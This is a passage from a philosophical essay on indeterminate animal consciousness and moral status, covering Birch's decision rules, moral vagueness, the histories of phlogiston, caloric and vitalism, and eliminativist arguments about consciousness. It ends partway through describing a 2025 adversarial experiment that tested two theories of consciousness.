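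Birch separates what a person objectively ought to do from what they ought to decide. The first may be indeterminate, but a person with one bandage and two injured animals still has to use it on one of them. He considers four rules that would give a definite answer about what to decide:

- Free choice: people may treat an indeterminate animal as conscious or as not conscious, provided that they are consistent in later decisions.
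- Equal treatment: people must treat the animal as conscious wherever it might suffer, exactly as if it were determinately conscious.
- Strict priority: people must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but the interests of determinately conscious animals always come first.
- Extra weight: people must treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but the interests of determinately conscious animals count for more, by some multiple.

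In a hypothetical case, a crew about to demolish an old pier finds a mouse with a broken leg, a crow with a broken wing, and a sponge growing on a post. As before, the mouse has both F and N and is determinately sentient, the crow has only F and its sentience is indeterminate, and the sponge has neither and is determinately not sentient.

Under free choice, one foreman may count crows as conscious and give the crow the same priority as the mouse, while another may not count them and leave the crow on the pier with the sponge. Under equal treatment, the crew could choose between the mouse and the crow by tossing a coin. Under strict priority, they must save the mouse, even if it has only a scratched ear and there are a hundred injured crows. Under extra weight with a multiple of two, the mouse outweighs one crow with an equally bad injury, but three such crows outweigh the mouse.

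| Rule | Difference the rule erases | Birch's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Between crow and mouse, or between crow and sponge, depending on the first choice | One arbitrary choice governs a vast number of later ones |
| Equal treatment | Between crow and mouse | It ignores the stronger claim of definite obligations |
| Strict priority | Between crow and sponge, whenever the crow's interests conflict with a mouse's | It favours animals for having brains like ours |
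| Extra weight | None | It also favours brains like ours, and any multiple seems arbitrary |

Dung says that all of Birch's options ignore one of these differences, but the extra-weight rule accounts for both, since it ranks the mouse above the crow and the crow above the sponge. Birch rejects it for other reasons.

Free choice rests on Robert Williams's principle that a person may decide to do anything that is not determinately wrong. Williams admits that the principle may cause "queasiness", because a person's first choice can commit them to a long series of acts that they would have had to condemn if they had chosen differently. Birch thinks this might be tolerable if indeterminate cases were rare. But the foreman's decision about one crow would also commit him to a policy on fish, octopuses and perhaps robots.

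Birch objects to equal treatment with a case in which someone can save only one of two animals from torture. The person has a definite obligation to save the one that is determinately conscious, but it is indeterminate whether they have the same obligation to the other, an animal like the crow. Birch finds it plausible that the definite obligation should take priority.

He tests the other two rules by imagining a species of bird that evolves a human capacity for introspection and ethics. The birds form a concept of consciousness from their own experience. This concept is indeterminate between F and the neural mechanism that produces F in birds. Humans have F but lack the birds' mechanism, so under the birds' concept it is indeterminate whether we are conscious. Under strict priority, the birds may put a bird's scratched foot ahead of a human's broken leg. Under free choice, they may treat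 us as if we felt nothing.

The example works because the birds and humans could know everything about each other's brains, and neither is mistaken about the other. Whether an animal counts as a determinate case depends partly on whose concept of consciousness is in use, and that seems a poor reason to give one animal's broken limb less weight than another's. Equal treatment avoids this problem, but it requires the crew to ignore the difference between a definite and an indefinite obligation. That may be easier to accept given that the difference depends on who formed the concept.

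### Why a probability does not fit

Someone who is unsure whether an animal is sentient can multiply the possible harm by its probability, as Chalmers did in arguing for sparing the zombies. If a fishmonger thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a shrimp feels pain, and that killing it roughly would do 10 units of harm if it does, the expected harm is 5 units. This figure is an average over two possibilities, that the shrimp feels pain and that it doesn't. One of them is true, though the fishmonger doesn't know which, and new evidence could raise or lower the 50 per cent.

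If the crow's consciousness is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether it is conscious. A zoologist who knew everything about crows would therefore have no uncertainty to express as a probability. She could still count a crow's pain at half the value of a mouse's, which would give the same results as a probability of 50 per cent. But that weight would be a policy, like the multiple in Birch's extra-weight rule, and nothing she could learn about crows would show that it was too high or too low.

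People may be unsure whether a case is indeterminate. Suppose someone gives a 30 per cent chance that the crow is definitely conscious, a 20 per cent chance that it definitely isn't, and a 50 per cent chance that there is no fact about whether it is. If its broken wing counts as 10 units of harm when the crow is definitely conscious, and as h units when there is no fact, the expected harm is 3 + 0.5h. Since h could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 8. The probabilities don't determine h, so this person still needs a rule like one of Birch's.

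Epistemicists, who think that vague words such as "bald" have exact cut-offs that nobody can detect, would say that h is unnecessary. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne, 2022) defends this approach to moral vagueness against several recent objections. If it is right, there is a fact about the crow's moral status that we don't know, and the fishmonger's method applies after all.

Many philosophers find it unbelievable that our messy use of "bald" could set an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, points out that this objection is weaker for a term like "orangutan", because there may be a natural boundary that speakers don't have to draw. This doesn't obviously help with the crow, because F and N may both be natural boundaries, and epistemicists would still have to explain why "conscious" refers to one and not the other.

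### Moral vagueness in ordinary cases

Dung agrees that moral status can't be indeterminate for a wide range of beings, but he thinks sentientists can accept a few borderline cases, because morality is full of them. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity, and that the same is true of $10.01, $10.02, and so on, but not of a million dollars. There are 99,999,000 steps of one cent between $10 and a million dollars, and it is hard to believe that any one of them takes you from definitely having an obligation to definitely having none. If none does, there must be some amounts for which it is indeterminate whether you ought to give that much. Dung credits this argument to the philosopher Cristian Constantinescu.

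Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives a similar example in which Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no particular second at which looking away becomes wrong. Dougherty says that you may save a friend at the expense of a few strangers but not very many, and suggests that thirteen might be a borderline number. He also wonders how much you must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to meet someone for dinner at seven.

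Parents supervise their children without knowing the exact second at which looking away becomes wrong, so a little moral vagueness doesn't make decisions impossible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral status must be determinate in every case, but a weaker one to the argument about the crow. A parent can avoid the borderline cases by looking up every few seconds. People who deal with birds, fish and octopuses can't avoid theirs as easily if the moral status of nearly all these animals is indeterminate.

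The source of the vagueness may matter as well. Schoenfield contrasts moral vagueness with the colour of the Kidd's Orange Red apple, which is on the border between red and orange. A popular explanation of the apple's vagueness is that people have never settled exactly what "red" covers. Even apple experts don't worry about its colour, but people do worry about whether an act is wrong. She argues that if a robust form of moral realism is true, moral vagueness must belong to the moral facts themselves, and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Sud replies in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* that a moral realist can explain moral vagueness as a feature of language.

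The indeterminacy between F and N is about what a word refers to, whereas the vagueness in Darryl's case is not, if Schoenfield is right. A realist could accept that there is no exact second at which Darryl's inattention becomes wrong, but deny that people's failure to choose between two meanings of "conscious" leaves the crow's moral status unsettled.

Schoenfield mentions a moral theory that would contain no vagueness. On this theory, people must always produce as much pleasure as possible, and there is always a fact about which outcome contains the most. Indeterminate consciousness would undermine the second condition. If there is no fact about whether a crow feels pleasure, there may be no fact about which rescue on the pier would produce the most. For some utilitarians, consciousness would therefore make an otherwise precise theory vague.

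### Whether rival criteria do better

Dung's other reply is that every plausible rival to sentience also has borderline cases. Some philosophers base moral status on having preferences, and others on rationality or the capacity to reflect. If materialism is true, each of these depends on complicated physical organisation that can vary by small steps. A child, for example, becomes rational gradually. Only properties from fundamental physics, such as electric charge, might have no borderline cases, and nobody bases moral status on those. Borderline cases alone are therefore no reason to replace sentience with rationality as the basis of moral status.

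This reply works well against the objection about blurred edges but less well against the objection about choosing between F and N. "Rational" seems to describe what a mind can do, however its brain does it. If a crow plans ahead well enough to count as rational, its lack of a neocortex doesn't cast doubt on its rationality. So a rival criterion could have borderline cases, as sentience does, without being indeterminate for whole classes of animals.

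*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the defence that thresholds for moral status are merely vague. It proposes that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences in moral status depend on how far beings are from the threshold. An exam could work this way if students who just passed got only slightly better prospects than those who just failed, and the large rewards went to those with much higher marks. It would then matter less which side of the threshold a borderline case fell on. The paper accepts that, on this view, there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are moral equals and that persons are superior to other animals.

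Making the threshold less steep would help with an animal that barely has a workspace, but not with a crow that has a rich one. The crow is far above the threshold if "conscious" refers to F, and far below it if "conscious" refers to N.

### Stipulating a line

A community could simply decide which animals to count as sentient, as legislators set an age of majority. Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in 2022, and the change did not require a discovery that 18-year-olds were already adults.

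Kammerer and Dung both consider this kind of solution and find it arbitrary. The comparison with adulthood shows why the arbitrariness is worse for animals. The age of adulthood decides only whether a seventeen-year-old can sign a contract or rent a flat, not whether she matters morally, and she will reach it next year. A line drawn around mammals would exclude a crow permanently, and it would decide whether anyone had to consider the crow's pain for its own sake.

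*It probably doesn't matter whether software can be made sentient* gives a more general reason to doubt that defining a word can settle moral status. It describes two physicalists, Alice and Bob, who agree about everything a computer is made of and how it is organised, but Alice says the computer is conscious and Bob says it isn't. Since neither believes in any non-physical property, they can disagree only about which physical property "conscious" refers to. The paper argues that even if one of them is right, the answer can't affect whether the computer has moral standing, because a being with moral standing matters for its own sake, and this shouldn't depend on what anyone's concepts happen to refer to.

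If the argument succeeds, it applies even more clearly to a committee that chooses a meaning. A committee can still choose a rule of conduct, which needs a different kind of justification. Legislators who protect crows could point out that crows avoid injury and that protecting them costs little, without claiming to have decided whether crows are conscious. People could criticize their rule as policy, but it wouldn't create or remove moral status.

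### Letting consciousness and moral status be indeterminate together

Sentientists could also give up the premise that moral status is mostly determinate. Kammerer notes that some might do so by adopting what Cutter (2017) calls "coordinated deflationism" in *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*. On this approach, when consciousness is indeterminate, so is moral importance. If there is no fact about whether the crow is conscious, there is also no fact about whether it matters in the way conscious beings do.

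The words "child" and "adult" can be coordinated in a similar way. It may be indeterminate whether a seventeen-year-old is a child, and also whether she is an adult, but wherever we draw the line between them, she is never both. Likewise, if we make "conscious" precise by choosing F, the crow is conscious and matters. If we choose N, it is not conscious and, according to sentientism, does not matter. Neither choice makes the crow conscious but without moral status, so sentientism can be true as a general principle even though it doesn't settle whether the crow matters.

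The same approach can apply to a single pain. *Ethical Implications of Indeterminate Cases of Consciousness* (2018) starts from the plausible idea that pains are bad because they are conscious states that their subjects are averse to. The injured octopus is certainly averse to something. If its state is not determinately conscious, on the coordinated view it is indeterminate whether the state is bad in the way a human pain is.

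This position is consistent and removes the contradiction on which the argument against sentientism relies. But the crew on the pier would still need one of Birch's rules to decide whom to save. Moral realists who adopt the position must also accept that how much an animal matters can be as unsettled as the meaning of a word. Birch, citing Cutter, observes that if a theory of ethics rules out vague obligations, it also rules out plausible forms of materialism.

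### How many unclear cases a threshold can bear

A moral threshold can have some borderline cases and still be useful. Birch expects few living species to be borderline cases. If most animals turned out to be borderline cases of a supposed natural kind, he says, scientists would have reason to doubt that the kind was natural and to look for a better grouping. With only a few borderline species, even the free-choice rule might be acceptable, because a person's first arbitrary decision would seldom affect a later one.

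Kammerer requires consciousness to be determinate in most cases, and whether it is depends on which cases we count. A fair test is how many of the animals whose status people dispute the threshold settles, because those are the cases they want it for. They don't need a theory to decide that bacteria don't suffer. If we also count every bacterium, plant and sponge, the threshold gives a definite answer about most living things even if every bird and fish is indeterminate.

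By that test, sentience would do badly if "conscious" were indeterminate between F and N. We could use it to classify mice and sponges, about which few people disagree, but not the crows and octopuses that people argue about. Sentience would do much better if "conscious" were only vague at the edges.

Even under the more damaging kind of indeterminacy, scientists studying animal minds could still discover whether a shrimp has F. If it does, it is in the same category as the crow, and three of Birch's four rules require people to take its suffering into account. If it has neither F nor N, it is in the same category as the sponge, and nobody owes it the consideration due to a conscious being.

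## Why some scientific concepts were discarded and others kept

Patricia Churchland's *Consciousness* (1983) lists respected concepts that scientists eventually gave up, including phlogiston, the ether and the crystal spheres of pre-Galilean astronomy. Zoologists may likewise stop asking which animals are conscious once they know in detail which animals' brains broadcast information and how.

When scientists abandon a theory, they can keep one of its words and change their beliefs about what it names, or they can conclude that the word never named anything. They could do either with "consciousness". Chemists kept "water" after finding that water was a compound, but they use "phlogiston" only to talk about history because they concluded that there was no such substance.

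### Phlogiston

The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early 1700s. He thought anything that could burn contained phlogiston and released it when it burned. Charcoal leaves hardly any ash, so it had to be almost pure phlogiston. On this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the enclosed air can absorb only so much phlogiston, and a mouse under the jar dies for the same reason, since breathing also gives off phlogiston.

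Chemists also used the theory to explain why tin or lead heated in air turns into a dull powder, called a calx. They thought the metal had lost its phlogiston. Smelters could turn the calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal, which supposedly put the phlogiston back. Because only the metals were supposed to contain phlogiston, the theory explained why metals are all shiny while their calces look like different kinds of earth. It also treated rusting and burning as the same kind of process, which chemists still do.

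Phlogiston theory implied that a metal should get lighter when it becomes a calx, because it loses phlogiston, but a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. Jean Rey discussed this weight gain in tin in 1630, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that it occurred in one metal after another. The weights alone didn't refute the theory, because its defenders could add an assumption. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that something heavier entered the metal as the phlogiston left.

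In 1774 Antoine Lavoisier sealed some tin in a glass vessel and heated it. The sealed vessel weighed the same before and after, so nothing had come in through the glass. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the vessel's weight rose by about as much as the tin's had. He concluded that the tin had taken something from the air inside.

He later heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. Seven or eight cubic inches of the air disappeared, and he collected 45 grains of red calx. When he heated this calx more strongly, it yielded 41½ grains of mercury and seven or eight cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. The gas accounted for the missing 3½ grains. The calx had turned back into metal without charcoal, so there was no obvious source for the phlogiston it was supposed to lack.

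The English chemist Joseph Priestley had already collected this gas and called it "dephlogisticated air". He thought things burned so well in it because it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. Lavoisier called it oxygen and said that burning things combine with it, which also explained the weights. Richard Kirwan tried to save phlogiston by identifying it with the gas we call hydrogen, but he gave up in 1791. Priestley defended the theory until he died in 1804.

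Lavoisier also made a serious mistake about oxygen. He named it from the Greek for "acid-former" because he thought every acid contained it. By 1810 Humphry Davy had evidence that hydrochloric acid contains none, but chemists kept the word and corrected the theory.

### Caloric and vital force

Lavoisier's list of elements included caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to make things hot. It could explain why a metal bar expands in a fire, since caloric flowing into the bar would push the metal's particles apart. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery, though the metal should have run out of caloric. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, and physicists came to treat heat as a form of energy. They dropped caloric but kept some results derived from it,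 such as Laplace's correction to Newton's formula for the speed of sound.

Vital force was supposed to distinguish living matter from dead matter. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, shows that "vitalism" covered several related claims, including that only living tissue could produce organic chemicals. Vitalism survived Friedrich Wöhler's artificial synthesis of urea in 1828, although textbooks often say that this ended it. Jöns Jakob Berzelius decided that urea must not be fully organic, and others worried that Wöhler had obtained one of his ingredients from an animal's horn. After Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from entirely inorganic materials in 1845, vitalists made narrower claims, and Louis Pasteur was still arguing decades after Wöhler's experiment that fermentation required living organisms.

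Hans Driesch argued for a vital factor in the growth of embryos. In 1891 he separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that physics and chemistry could only partly explain development. LaPorte points out that biologists rejected this conclusion long before they understood the mechanisms. In 1983, two critics of vitalism admitted that biologists were still far from a full theory of development.

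### Atoms, genes and life

Other concepts have survived even though scientists were badly wrong about the things those concepts named. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and John Dalton, who revived the idea in the early 1800s, thought atoms couldn't be divided. Physicists have since learned to split atoms but didn't conclude that atoms don't exist.

Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever it is in sperm and egg cells that determines inherited traits, and he deliberately avoided guessing what that was. Biologists later pictured genes as beads on a string, and then as stretches of DNA. They now know that many genes come in separate pieces and that some overlap. They still use the concept, though they have no single agreed definition of it. They have also kept it without reducing genetics to chemistry, according to the biologist Ernst Mayr, whom LaPorte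 quotes. Mayr's reason is that concepts such as gene and mutation don't appear in chemistry textbooks.

Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force but kept the concept of life, even though "life" is also hard to define and they disagree about whether viruses are alive.

| What people wanted to explain | What they proposed | What happened to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Burning and rusting | Phlogiston | Chemists dropped it |
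| Heat | Caloric | Physicists dropped it |
| Life | Vital force | Biologists dropped it |
| Chemical combination | Atoms | Chemists kept them but gave up indivisibility |
| Inheritance | Genes | Biologists kept them and revised the concept repeatedly |

All the concepts in the first column survived, because each described something people had noticed before they had a theory of it. Only some of the proposals in the second column survived, depending largely on whether scientists found something that did most of what was proposed. Dalton used atoms, which he thought were indivisible, to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, and divisible atoms explain this equally well. Phlogiston was supposed to leave a metal when it burned, but Lavoisier found that oxygen combined with the metal instead.

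Even the rejection of phlogiston was partly a choice. The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists gave it up too soon. A metal does lose electrons when it rusts, and its electrons also help make it shiny. A chemist in 1900 could have said that phlogiston consisted of electrons and that Stahl had only been wrong about the details.

### Whether "phlogiston" referred to anything

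How words refer to things determines whether we should say that Stahl was wrong about phlogiston or that there was no phlogiston. According to the descriptive account, a word refers to whatever fits most of the beliefs its users associate with it, or the most important ones. On this account, phlogiston never existed, because nothing fits enough of what Stahl believed about it. Oxygen does exist, because it fits most of what Lavoisier believed about it, even though he was wrong that every acid contains it.

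The causal account treats other words as Kripke and Putnam treated "water". On this account, a word refers to whatever its users were in contact with, or trying to explain, when they introduced it, however wrong their beliefs about it were. This can make reference too easy. If "phlogiston" meant whatever is responsible for burning, Stahl was talking about oxygen and was wrong only about which way it moved during burning. Few people would accept that, so defenders of the account usually add that the thing must be roughly the kind of thing the speakers had in mind.

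The philosopher Stephen Stich once argued that science might show that there are no beliefs or desires. He withdrew the argument in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) because he had moved from "our everyday theory of beliefs is badly wrong" to "there are no beliefs" without explaining how wrong a theory has to be before its words refer to nothing. The conclusion may follow on the descriptive account of reference, but on the causal account beliefs could exist even if our theory of them is badly wrong, just as water existed when people were wrong about what it was.

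Stich also doubted that finding the correct account of reference would settle the matter. To test an account against the history of science, someone would already have to know which past words had referred to something. He suggested that personalities and politics may play a part when scientists decide between "there are no such things" and "they are not what we thought". On that view, a true theory of the brain would not settle whether consciousness exists.

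Philip Kitcher gave a more precise account of the phlogiston case in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). He argued that the same expression can refer to something on one occasion and to nothing on another, because the speaker can pick out its referent in different ways. Priestley referred to nothing when he used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, but he referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas he had collected and breathed. His claim that a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air than in the same amount of ordinary air was therefore true.

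People may also use "consciousness" in both ways, sometimes to point to an example, such as a toothache, and sometimes to mean whatever fits a philosopher's description. If nothing fits the description, the word refers to nothing in the second use, but it may still refer to something in the first.

### Everyday psychology as a theory

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) set out an influential version of the argument that Stich later criticised. Churchland argued that everyday psychology is a theory and, like any theory, could be false. He considered it a theory because people use general rules about beliefs and desires to explain and predict behaviour. For example, we expect a man who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry to take an umbrella.

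Churchland expected scientists to replace everyday psychology and conclude that there had never been any beliefs. He gave three reasons to suspect that everyday psychology is false. First, it tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how a child hits a moving car with a snowball. Second, it has barely improved since the ancient Greeks, and people have stopped applying it to things such as the wind and the sea, which they once thought could be angry. Third, it fits poorly with physics, biology and neuroscience.

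Critics answered that nobody can coherently believe there are no beliefs. Churchland replied with a parody in which a vitalist says that anyone who denies the vital spirit must be dead, so their denial is meaningless. The vitalist assumes that only a vital spirit can make someone alive, which is what the other person denies. Churchland thought his critics likewise assumed that only beliefs could give a statement meaning.

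Churchland's evidence concerned beliefs and desires, and it applies less easily to pain. People do have a theory about pain, including what causes it and what they do to stop it, and much of that theory may be wrong. But a person with a toothache feels the pain and doesn't propose it to explain why they are holding their jaw. Anyone who extends his argument to phenomenal consciousness has to show that people propose experience, too, as part of a theory.

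### Laudan's list

Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) argues against inferring that a successful theory must be roughly true and that its main terms must refer to real things. Laudan listed a dozen theories that had been successful in their time, including phlogiston, caloric, vital force, the ether supposed to carry light, and the four humours of ancient medicine. He thought anyone could extend the list "ad nauseam". The paper is sometimes used to argue that our present concepts will probably fail as well.

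Laudan's list shows that a successful theory can be about something that doesn't exist, but not how often this happens, because he collected only failures. Other philosophers object that some of his examples, such as the humours, never made precise predictions. They also point out that scientists often kept the part of a theory that had produced its success, as physicists kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for light after giving up his ether. Stich pointed out that any claim that a theory on the list was about nothing relies on an account of reference.

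Eliminativists about consciousness would also have trouble using the list without undermining their own view. If past failures gave us reason to expect scientists to discard any concept now in use, scientists might discard "neuron" and "information", and eliminativists expect concepts like these to replace consciousness. Eliminativists need a reason to think that consciousness in particular is more like phlogiston than like genes.

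### The comparison with vital force

Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, tries to give such a reason. He imagines a vitalist who admits that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but says the really hard problem is life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine something that does all these things without being alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist can't imagine this, because there is nothing more to being alive than doing these things. He says people make the same mistake when they expect experience to be left over after scientists have explained everything the mind does.

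Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, recalls a biology teacher who believed in a vital force because he could not imagine how living things could come from dead molecules. She replies that being unable to imagine something is a fact about the person. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks science could never explain consciousness because nobody can see how it would. It gives no positive reason to expect that science will succeed, though, and she doesn't claim that it does.

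In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers rejects the comparison between life and consciousness. He argues that vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could do such complicated things as reproduce and adapt, and that they had nothing left to ask once biologists had explained this. An explanation of how the brain discriminates, remembers and reports would still leave people asking why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers thinks that there was never a comparable problem about life, and that Dennett had to invent his vitalist for that reason.

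Chalmers says the same about heat and light. If someone felt that physicists had left something out of their theory of light, the missing part could only be what it is like to see light. Physicists could reasonably leave that experience for later, but people studying consciousness can't, because it is what they are trying to explain. He also rejects Dennett's demand for independent evidence of experience, since nobody introduced experience to explain something else. If he is right, consciousness belongs in the first column of the table, with burning, heat and life.

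Dennett says he can find only functions in his own consciousness. His examples include his delight in some things, his inability to hold more than a few items in mind at once, and his ability to be moved to tears by the memory of someone who has died. He says that if we subtract all of these, nothing remains except some people's conviction that there is something more. Chalmers replies with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg: if we subtracted the hue from a colour, perhaps nothing noticeable would remain, but colour also has brightness and saturation. Likewise, even if experience couldn't exist without functions, it might still be more than functions.

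Dennett and Chalmers each accuse the other of assuming the conclusion, and Chalmers concedes that the charge is partly fair. He adds that in informal surveys most people say that something besides functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, Dennett's own university. This makes it reasonable to ask Dennett for a strong argument, but it isn't proof. Most people watching a log burn in 1750 would have said that something was leaving it, and could have cited the smoke as evidence, but the concept of phlogiston was later discarded.

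### What the vitalists actually asked

Chalmers's reply includes a claim about the past that historians can check. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that the comparison with vitalism has merit and that we should be sceptical of Chalmers's conclusion. Garrett (2003), in *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew*, describes how Grew, an English botanist and vitalist, argued in 1701 that life was incorporeal and that material atoms, whatever their shapes, could not have it. Grew added that the parts of a watch are no more alive when assembled than when they lie in a heap.

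This sounds like Dennett's imaginary vitalist. Grew was asking how any arrangement of matter could amount to life, and a better account of what the arrangement did might not have satisfied him. Chalmers therefore goes too far when he says that vitalists never had a hard problem of life. But one botanist's example doesn't show that many people had it, and Chalmers could reply that the problem seemed hard to Grew only because Grew thought life included sensation.

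LaPorte offers some support for that reply. Scientists refuted vitalist claims about which causes operate in living things. Justus Liebig's vital force, for example, was supposed to be a force like gravity, so chemists could look for it and fail to find it. But other vitalists argued that only an immaterial spirit could be conscious, and one was still using this as a main argument in 1939. No discovery about digestion or heredity answered that argument. According to Garrett, many early twentieth-century materialists in biology accepted that the mind was a separate problem. The mechanists therefore won the argument about life partly because they left consciousness out of it.

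LaPorte was answering John Searle, who drew a hopeful lesson from the same history. Searle thinks that life stopped seeming mysterious once biologists understood its mechanisms, and that consciousness, which he considers real, will do the same. Eliminativists draw the opposite lesson. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, restates their argument without endorsing it. Biologists discarded the concept of vital force, or *élan vital*, once they understood metabolism, cells and genes, and eliminativists predict that phenomenal consciousness will turn out to be a similarly confused category.

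Searle compares consciousness to life, a concept biologists kept, while eliminativists compare it to the life force, or *élan vital*, which biologists dropped. The history of biology doesn't show which comparison is right. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014) suggests that the choice is largely one of wording. According to the essay, we could say that *élan vital* is whatever properties define life, that it doesn't exist, or that everything has a little of it, and we have the same three options for consciousness. The essay accepts that the wording may still affect our moral intuitions. For example, someone who believes that only conscious beings matter will treat a crab very differently after reading that nothing is conscious than after reading that everything is.

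### What the history can predict

Past cases don't give a useful estimate of how likely scientists are to discard the concept of consciousness. There are too few of them, people choose them to make a point, and nobody agrees on which ones consciousness resembles. But they do count against some confident predictions. Chemists discarded phlogiston after several generations had found it familiar and useful, so those qualities don't guarantee that a concept will survive. A concept can also survive without an agreed definition, as "gene" has for more than a century while its definition kept changing.

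The history also suggests that scientists may discard part of what people now call consciousness and keep the rest. They could reject the idea that experience is private and ineffable, as they rejected Dalton's claim that atoms are indivisible, and still say that a scalded hand hurts. Showing that it doesn't hurt, or that hurting is only a tendency to judge that it does, would take an argument about pain itself, because the rejection of phlogiston doesn't establish either claim.

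A concept may also lose importance without anyone refuting it. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* notes that people ask "What is life?" less and less as biologists discover more of its mechanisms, and suggests that "What is consciousness?" may fade in the same way. Biologists can leave the question about life open because a virologist can develop a vaccine without deciding whether viruses are alive. But a cook who thinks that only conscious beings matter can't leave open whether crabs are conscious.

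## Arguments for dropping the concept of consciousness

People who want to drop the concept of consciousness may hold any of three views, all called eliminativism. One is that the concept is useless in the laboratory. Another is that it is too vague for there to be a fact about whether a crab, for example, is conscious. The third is that nothing, humans included, has ever been phenomenally conscious. Someone could hold any one of these views without the other two.

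*Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) distinguishes the claim that something doesn't exist from the claim that we should stop talking about it. The physicist Ernst Mach did not believe in atoms, but he thought physicists should keep using the idea because it helped them make predictions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, by contrast, didn't deny that inner mental states existed, but he thought psychologists could explain behaviour without them.

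| Claim about the concept | What it denies | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| It is useless to science | That researchers should go on using it | Consciousness itself |
| It is too vague | That there is an answer for every being | Each person's way of pointing to their own experience |
| It names nothing | That any state is phenomenally conscious | Pains, sights and sounds, understood as physical states with certain effects |

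### Measures that disagree

Suppose an experimenter flashes a square on a screen for a few thousandths of a second and then covers it with a pattern. The participant says she saw nothing, but when the experimenter makes her guess between a square and a circle, she is right much more often than chance. She consciously saw the square by one common measure of consciousness, which relies on forced choices like this, but not by another, which relies on what people say about their experience.

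Liz Irvine argued in 2012 that researchers have no good way to choose between measures of consciousness. Forced choices give stable results that don't depend on how cautious the participant is, but using them means attributing experiences to people who deny having them. Critics say forced choices measure only how well the senses process information. Free reports, confidence ratings and bets are closer to what people acknowledge experiencing, but their results change with how the experimenter words the question, and these methods probably miss some experiences.

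Disagreement over how to measure consciousness also affects the search for its mechanism in the brain. Neuroscientists look for this mechanism by comparing brain activity when consciousness is present with activity when it is absent, so they need a measure to distinguish the two. With a generous measure they find early activity that may be only sensory processing, while with a strict one they find later activity connected with attention. Irvine thinks the mechanisms found in these ways have no more in common than any arbitrary collection of mechanisms for perceiving and thinking.

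Her argument for dropping the concept has four premises:

1. Different measures of consciousness conflict, and they pick out different mechanisms.
2. No measure is both reliable and faithful to what people mean by "conscious", so anyone who settles on one is defining consciousness by decree.
3. Using the word anyway leads researchers to argue at cross purposes and to make poor predictions.
4. They have a better alternative, which is to name exactly what they measured, such as correct guessing or confidence.

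The argument leaves open whether the participant saw the square. Irvine's conclusion is about which concepts scientists should use, and consciousness could be real even if the concept of it is not useful to them.

Some researchers want to drop only phenomenal consciousness and keep access consciousness, because they can test for access. In an experiment by George Sperling, people who briefly saw a grid of letters said they had seen all of them but could name only a few. Block thinks they experienced more letters than they could report. Dehaene and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that whether people had experiences they could not report did not yet seem to be "a scientifically addressable question". Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have proposed testing this indirectly, by finding a brain signature that accompanies clear cases of experience and then looking for it when people report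 nothing. If it appeared, Block could take it as a sign of unreported experience. A critic could say that the signature must also accompany unconscious processing, and no further report could settle the matter.

The history of thermometers suggests a reply to Irvine. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree by several degrees in between, and for a long time physicists had no theory of heat that could show which was right. They kept the concept of temperature anyway. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared the kinds of thermometer by checking which gave the most consistent readings from one specimen to the next, and later theory largely supported his preference for those filled with gas. Consciousness researchers may be at the same stage. But physicists were free to let temperature depart from how hot things feel. Forced-choice tests already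 give more consistent results than other measures of consciousness, and critics object that these results depart from what the participant says she experienced.

### The 2025 trial

A large experiment in *Nature* shows how far researchers can get with the current concept of consciousness. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) sets two leading theories against each other. Dehaene and Tononi, the theories' main developers, were among the co-authors. Supporters of both theories and a neutral group agreed in advance which results would count for or against each. The team then showed 256 people clearly visible pictures, such as faces and letters, for different lengths of time. They recorded brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, with magnetoencephalography,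 which detects magnetic fields outside the head, and with electrodes inside the skulls of some patients.

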